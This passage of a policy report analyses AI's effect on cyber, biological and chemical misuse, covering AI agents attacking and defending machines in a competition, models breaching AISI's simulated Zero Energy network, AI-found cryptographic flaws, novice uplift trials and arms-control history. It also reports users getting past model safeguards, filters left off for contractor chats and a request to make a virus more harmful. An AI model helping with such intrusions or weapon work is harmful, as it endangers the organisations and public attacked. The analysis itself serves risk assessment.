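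Some kinds of conflict don't follow this pattern. If a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor may miss, and the ship probably can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. When both sides add missiles, more of the attacker's missiles hit the ship, however many interceptors it has. Defence gains the advantage only if the defender can cover almost every point of attack. This is possible in principle for software, which has a finite number of flaws, but somebody has to find nearly all of them and install the fixes.

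### A program with ten flaws

The same reasoning gives the chance that an attacker has at least one way in. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability d. The attacker can use a particular flaw if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability a(1 − d). An attack is therefore possible with probability 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰.

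In the table, both sides are always equally good at finding flaws (a = d in the second column). The other two columns show what happens if the organisation using the program installs only some of the fixes.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes installed | 95% installed | Half installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 95% | 99% |
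| 0.9 | 61% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 46% | 99.9% |

As AI improves on both sides, the risk to an organisation that installs every fix rises to 94 per cent and then falls back to where it started. If the organisation installs only half of the fixes, the risk never falls, and better AI helps only the attacker. Even an organisation that misses one fix in twenty still faces a 46 per cent risk when both sides find almost every flaw.

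The result also depends on the size of the program. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attack is almost certain to be possible even if both sides find 99 per cent of them and the organisation installs every fix. To bring the risk back down to 9.5 per cent, the defender would have to find all but about one flaw in 10,000. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

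A third assumption, that the two sides search independently, probably makes the table too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw once the defender has fixed it. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

A head start also matters a great deal. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and fixing each of the ten flaws, and attackers have a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that an attack is possible is about 5 per cent. If the two percentages are swapped, it is 99.9 per cent. Giving defenders the best models a few months early can therefore be very valuable, provided they use the time to install fixes.

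### One flaw or many steps?

The table already accounts for an attacker needing only one flaw, but it covers only the first step of an attack. After breaking in, the attacker usually has to find something valuable, reach other machines and avoid notice throughout. If defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of eight steps, they will notice about 83 per cent of attacks (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). Detection helps only if someone responds before the attacker finishes, and AI shortens the time available.

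Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own networks and being able to test a program before anyone else has it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that developers fixed it before releasing the affected version. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI for defenders: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

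*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September post in which Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attack either works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

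Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, so an AI can try again. A defender works on systems that people are using, and a bad repair can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to judge each further step partly by whether they could reverse it.

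This argument is strong for actions such as disconnecting a hospital's servers. It is weaker for finding flaws in a program that nobody is using yet, because a defender's AI can also fail repeatedly there without harming anyone. This suggests that AI will help software makers sooner than it helps the organisations that run their software.

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, predicts that if attackers and defenders had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something. These include niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, and insiders, who can use their own passwords instead of exploiting an unknown software flaw.

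### When AI agents attack each other

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) directly tested AI agents in both attack and defense, running 23 matches on a hacking competition platform in October 2025. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each team used one AI agent to attack its opponent's machine and another to defend its own. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their machine's services stopped working. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

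The 23 matches gave 46 team results. Which side did better depends on what counts as a successful defence.

| Result | Teams | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the opponent out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

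Defenders did significantly better by the loosest measure, but there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence by either of the stricter ones. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. The fall from 54.3 to 23.9 per cent supports Chismon's point, because defending agents often disrupted services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

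However, the study doesn't establish near-parity, because it was small and could easily have missed a real difference. By the strictest measure, attackers were 13 percentage points ahead, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a defensive lead of about 4 points to an attacking lead of about 30. The defenders also began with full control of their own machines, while the attackers had only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes was too short for many attacks. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

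The study shows that an AI can repair a flaw without making the organisation safer, because the repair may break something or leave attackers another way in. It cannot show how much better the models of late 2026 are at attacking or defending.

### Organisations that are slow to update

The competition gave every team an active defender, which many organisations do not have. In August 2025 Murphy and Stone argued that most discussion of the balance between attackers and defenders assumes a defender who notices a growing threat and spends more to meet it. They call organisations that do this "leading-edge", and large technology companies are the typical example. "Trailing-edge" organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates.

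Murphy and Stone base their argument on published research and surveys, including a British government survey of businesses. In that survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. These businesses resemble the right-hand column of the ten-flaw example.

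So far, many such organisations have avoided serious attacks because attackers had too few skilled people to go after every vulnerable target. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour and has a 5 per cent chance of extracting $20,000. The expected return is only $1,000, so a criminal seeking profit would leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack has an expected profit of $800, even though the firm's defences are no worse. AI could therefore cause a large rise in attacks without discovering anything new.

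Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to exploit newly discovered flaws sooner, so organisations that merely reach today's best practice will still be too slow. They think many firms will spend more on security only after an attack hurts them. Firms have too little reason to spend, because customers suffer much of the harm when criminals steal their data.

The argument holds only if a lack of cheap labour is what limits attackers. Criminals also have to collect and launder the money, and they risk prison. If those constraints matter more, attacks will rise by less than the fall in their cost suggests. Murphy and Stone had no data on this when they wrote, but some has become available in 2026.

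### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

AI has increased the number of software flaws that people find. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI has enabled people to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

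Finding more flaws does not necessarily make software less secure, because the flaws already existed and defenders can repair only the ones they know about. But organisations have to install each repair as an update, and those that are slow to do so may fall further behind. An unpatched flaw is dangerous only if attackers find it too, which becomes more likely as open-weight models improve.

### The rise in attacks

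The evidence on attacks changed during the autumn. When Chismon's post appeared in September, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. As late as 3 November, according to Martin, experts saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, though Horne was warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

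On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors. The attackers combined automated tools, originally built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

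None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were "noisy", or easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. As Murphy and Stone had predicted, AI made ordinary attacks on neglected systems cheaper. Organisations may still fail to prevent these attacks, since most of the recommended precautions are years old and many organisations have not taken them.

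Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on three well-resourced institutions: the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Even institutions with large budgets may run some outdated systems.

### Can AI break into a well-defended network?

Good security practice stops today's typical attacks, but the strongest models can do more than the tools criminals were using in November. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed in consultation with the NCSC. The network has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

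KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had spent five months building the network, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

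The test left out much of what a good defender does. Nobody monitored the network, so AISI could not tell whether a security team would have detected and expelled the models. The network was smaller than those of most large companies, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally limit what users can do with these models. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

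Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump in performance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult category.

The NCSC responded to AISI's result the same day with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards, but it also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. It also says the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation.

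The NCSC advised organisations to remove from the internet anything that doesn't need to be there, and to install updates on everything else within hours instead of days. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of installing updates even within two weeks. If open-weight models catch up during 2027, as the agency expects, these businesses have perhaps a year to change.

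### Weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without the key. While repairing a flaw in one program can take minutes, replacing a flawed encryption method can take years because millions of programs and devices may use it.

On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, contrasts the calm joint statement with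 this more urgent notice. The two are compatible if an attack is not yet practical but replacing the older encryption will take a long time.

A day later, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He distinguished it from a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption that Anthropic had published that week.

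On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies told the US government before the public disclosure, and now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

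In one respect, this is a success for defence, because the people who found the weaknesses reported them and a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. Governments that had tried to limit strong encryption in the 1990s were also telling people to adopt it faster.

But the secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could do the same, perhaps without reporting it. Others also know from the public announcement that there are weaknesses to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

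New encryption cannot protect data that someone has already copied. A spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2025 may be able to read them once a practical attack exists, even if the sender upgrades in 2027. This is an exception to the theory that defenders win once they have repaired every flaw, because the repair comes too late for those messages. The potential harm depends on which encryption methods are affected and how expensive an attack would be, and neither is public.

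### Who gains, and when?

AI's short-term and long-term effects differ because existing software contains decades of flaws. Suppose a large program has 1,000 flaws, programmers add ten a month, and defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. The number eventually settles at about 100 (10 ÷ 0.1), but after a year there are still about 350. If AI lets defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month, the number falls to about 35 in six months and settles at 20. If programmers also use AI to catch nine in ten new flaws before release, the number settles at two.

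The old flaws are therefore mainly a temporary problem. They help attackers while repairs lag behind, but defenders will benefit once they have cleared the backlog. Nobody knows how long that will take, and AI could prolong it by producing new code faster than anyone can test it.

An organisation benefits from this work only if it installs the fixes.

| | Over the next year or two | In the long run |
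|---|---|---|
| **Well defended** | Uncertain: AI finds flaws for both sides, and attackers get strong models within months | Probably favours defenders, if they find nearly all flaws and install repairs quickly |
| **Poorly defended** | Favours attackers, who can now afford many more targets | Favours attackers, unless someone else keeps the systems up to date |

In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC similarly considers a "digital divide" almost certain between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number of more vulnerable ones. Some of the vulnerable systems can catch up. A small firm that moves its email to a large provider is protected by that provider's security team, and automatic updates protect people who never think about security. Neither helps a factory whose control system no longer receives updates or a hospital that cannot switch off a scanner.

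An organisation's poor defences also harm people outside it. A patient has no control over whether a hospital updates its software, and criminals can reach a well-protected company through a small supplier. Average security could therefore get worse for several years even if the best-defended companies become safer than ever.

This gives the misuse claim limited support. By late 2026, AI was increasing the harm from cybercrime, mostly through known weaknesses that organisations could have fixed. These losses add to AI's expected harm, but the attacks observed in 2026 are weak evidence for a civilisation-ending catastrophe, since people can restore most computer systems from backups. An attack that disabled power or water for weeks would be far more serious, and neither Zero Energy nor the competition between agents tested whether AI could carry one out.

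## How much does AI add to the risk of biological and chemical attack?

Biology is central to the argument that misuse of AI could outweigh its benefits, because a contagious disease can spread from a single successful release, and vaccines for a new disease usually take months. Chemical weapons don't multiply, so an attacker who wants to kill a million people needs enough poison for a million people and a way to deliver it. The same increase in attackers' skill is therefore likely to add more to the risk of catastrophe from biological weapons than from chemical ones.

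How much AI adds to the risk depends on how much more it helps an attacker than the internet alone does. Researchers can't measure this directly, because helping volunteers build a weapon could break national laws and international treaties, and publishing the results could help real attackers. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria.

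### Three ways of measuring uplift

The easiest way to study this risk is to give AI and human experts the same questions. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the experts. Such tests measure what a model knows, but not whether a novice would ask it the right questions or could follow its advice. Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached top scores on the public tests, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. It is hard to tell what these scores mean for the real risk, because the tests leave out many complications of actual work.

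Planning exercises are closer to real misuse. People draw up an attack plan with or without AI, and experts grade it. In an early exercise published in 2024, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans made with a language model and those made with the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that the early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and soon went out of date. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards gave substantial help with a task that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. However, a plan that experts grade highly may still fail in a laboratory.

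In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, and compare how many succeed. Of the three methods, only a trial with physical tasks tests what novices can do with their hands. But trials are slow and expensive, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

### Novices at a computer

AI has helped novices most with work that they can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices got about 5 per cent of answers right with the internet alone and about 17 per cent with several leading models from 2025. With the models, they also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

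With AI, novices' accuracy rose about 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The comparison with experts may also overstate the novices' relative ability, because novices had ample time while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI did not help novices on a long virology task for which they all had the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper spared the novices the search for information, where AI would have helped most. They also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. AI could therefore help novices more even if models don't improve, as people learn when to rely on its answers.

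### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found a much smaller benefit. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

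The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. A consortium of AI companies helped fund the trial and commented on its design, but had no authority over it.

| Trial and measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
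|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: correct answers | about 5% | about 17% | 4.16, as odds (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues: finished the main laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues: kept cells growing | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| Hong and colleagues: estimate for a typical laboratory task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

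Only nine people finished the main sequence, four of them with AI. With so few finishers, the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter, multiplying them by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that they gave no help.

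Other results suggest that AI gave some help. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated an 86 per cent probability that AI makes success on a typical task more likely. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through.

The trial was easier than a real project because the researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks. But a real attacker could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

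### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because videos show people what to do. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case better models would help novices more.

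In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for evidence of bad advice in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task that begins with choosing materials, which people can do at a computer. The original records showed that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, so laboratory skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

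In fact, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), compared with 21 per cent based on the original records.

If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice accounted for many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help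 a novice.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group kept cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard. In an earlier laboratory study, Anthropic had also seen no uplift, but noted that everyone "did surprisingly well", according to extracts collected by AI for Less Suffering. Even so, only about one novice in seventeen finished the main sequence of the 2025 trial. Inexperience still stops most beginners for a couple of months, though not people who already have training.

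### From a design to a weapon

AI can also design harmful substances. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a drug-discovery model could propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) repeats. The molecules were only computer predictions. The demonstration was a striking example of dual use, but a lack of designs had not been holding back chemical attackers, who already had well-known poisons to choose from.

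Later work raised similar concerns about biology. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used AI to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. AI agents can now operate specialised design tools for users who give instructions in ordinary conversation, so users need less training. Only 3 per cent of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

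Weapon designs often fail, so an attacker has to make and test them. Testing is especially hard for a new weapon, because there are no earlier results to rely on. The attacker must also obtain regulated materials and produce enough of the agent to cause mass harm. AI can advise on these steps, but it doesn't provide a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, partly because public studies rarely cover the whole process. Chemical weapons have received less study than biological ones.

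### What developers conclude about their models

Developers can test their models without safeguards, and they publish some of these tests in documents called system cards. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk, the first of its products to receive that rating. A model rated "High" can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, has the same rating for biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck, and the higher rating of "Critical" for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

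These ratings are partly precautionary, so a high rating does not mean that a company has proved its model dangerous. Anthropic, for example, says it strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for models that could help people make weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, though it was not certain, and judged that the model had not reached the higher one. With safeguards in place, it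 considered the risk low but "not negligible."

The expert ratings behind this judgement varied. On a scale from 0 to 4, biologists gave the model a median score of 2 for uplift, the level at which it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody rated it equal to a world-leading expert. Reviewers found that it presented guesses as figures and made errors of a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, so an expert may gain more from it than a novice.

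Models may be close to the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its decision on that threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes exercises in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the reports would have taken the teams 15 working days to produce without the model. The equivalent estimate for reports produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 remains below the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed it. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily tell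 whether a company is applying its own rule.

### Attempts at misuse and gaps in safeguards

Some people have already tried to use AI for dangerous biological work. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, all involving scientists whose research could have supported the development of weapons. In one case, according to WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon, but they suggest that studies of novices miss part of the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes experts more efficient.

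Safeguards have not always worked. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Anthropic's tiered access also covers biology. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer.

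This arrangement depends on the company applying its safeguards everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

### How much risk does a given uplift add?

Uplift multiplies the risk that exists without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills ten million people. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, it would add about 4,000 expected deaths a year. Making it 2.6 times as likely would add about 16,000, and ten times as likely about 90,000.

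Nobody knows how likely an attack is without AI. If it is very unlikely, even a large uplift may leave it unlikely, but a small uplift matters if the risk is already high. A ratio measured in a student laboratory also may not carry over to an attack. AI could also encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, which trials with paid volunteers can't measure.

### Screening, surveillance and vaccines

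Bengio and colleagues discuss whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity, but not in biology. They think the balance in cybersecurity depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. Similar choices matter in biology, but defenders cannot distribute a new vaccine as quickly as a software update.

One defence is to stop attackers from getting the materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the attacker has used, including an open-weight one with no safeguards. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so even if 95 per cent of suppliers screened their orders, the other 5 per cent could undo much of the benefit. Gounder points to gaps in DNA screening and in the American rules on risky research.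 Screening methods also have to keep improving, and Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that would get past them.

Early detection limits the damage from a successful attack, but only if health authorities act on the warning. If infections double every week, a surveillance system that notices the outbreak four weeks earlier finds it when one-sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI is changing how people build such systems, which have to keep pace with the technology's growing capabilities.

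AI can also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Bengio and colleagues think this is likely to be a key protection, given the weaknesses of present safeguards. But design is often the shortest stage. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. To shorten the wait substantially, AI would have to help with those stages too, and governments would need factories ready before an outbreak.

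Bengio and colleagues mention developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, improving laboratory security, and reducing the spread of disease indoors. Amodei also recommends the last of these. Cleaner indoor air would also reduce ordinary infections, so governments could justify paying for it even if no attack came.

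## What does the history of dual-use technologies show?

No known biological or chemical attack has depended on AI, so estimates of the danger rest on trials, expert ratings and assumptions. Older dual-use technologies have much longer records. Governments have tried to restrict nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons and encryption, with very different results. These four cases can't support a precise forecast for AI, but they suggest when restriction works and how reassuring a good record is.

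### Nuclear technology

Knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb spread early. From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory paid a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and their design was credible. But they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the reactors and enrichment plants that make these materials are hard to hide.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine countries do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed.

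Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors measure a country's nuclear material, compare the results with its records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

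*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this system among the strongest precedents for controlling AI, because it combines agreed rules with verification and enforcement. But it has serious gaps. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. The treaty is only part of the reason Kennedy's fear did not come true, because American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build bombs.

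The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. But Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Supporters of deterrence also credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, though we can't test that claim.

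Several incidents could have made the record far worse. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and by several accounts another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had caused it. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute findings reported in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

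The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187, but SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, told AFP that nuclear risks are rising. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* also reports that states are moving warheads out of storage and onto delivery systems. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

### Chemistry

Chemical weapons need no rare material, so any country with a chemical industry can make them, and no country would give up that industry. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed nearly half of humanity. Haber also directed the first large chlorine attack, near Ypres in April 1915. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead.

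Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the Hague Declarations of 1899 banned projectiles filled with gas but left a loophole for gas released from canisters, which is how Germany first used it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession, and provided for no inspections.

Even so, Germany and its main enemies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of reprisal. Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale, but never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that gas has some military value, since masks make it harder for soldiers to breathe, see and shoot. Most governments decided that this advantage was not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. Nuclear weapons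 are more horrible, but so effective that the states that have them keep them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. It sorts chemicals by risk and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants. A member can also demand an inspection of a site it suspects. Inspectors stay on site throughout the destruction of a country's stockpile, according to OPCW. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon on 7 July 2023. By then, OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared stockpiles (OPCW, 2023). Eight states had declared them, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

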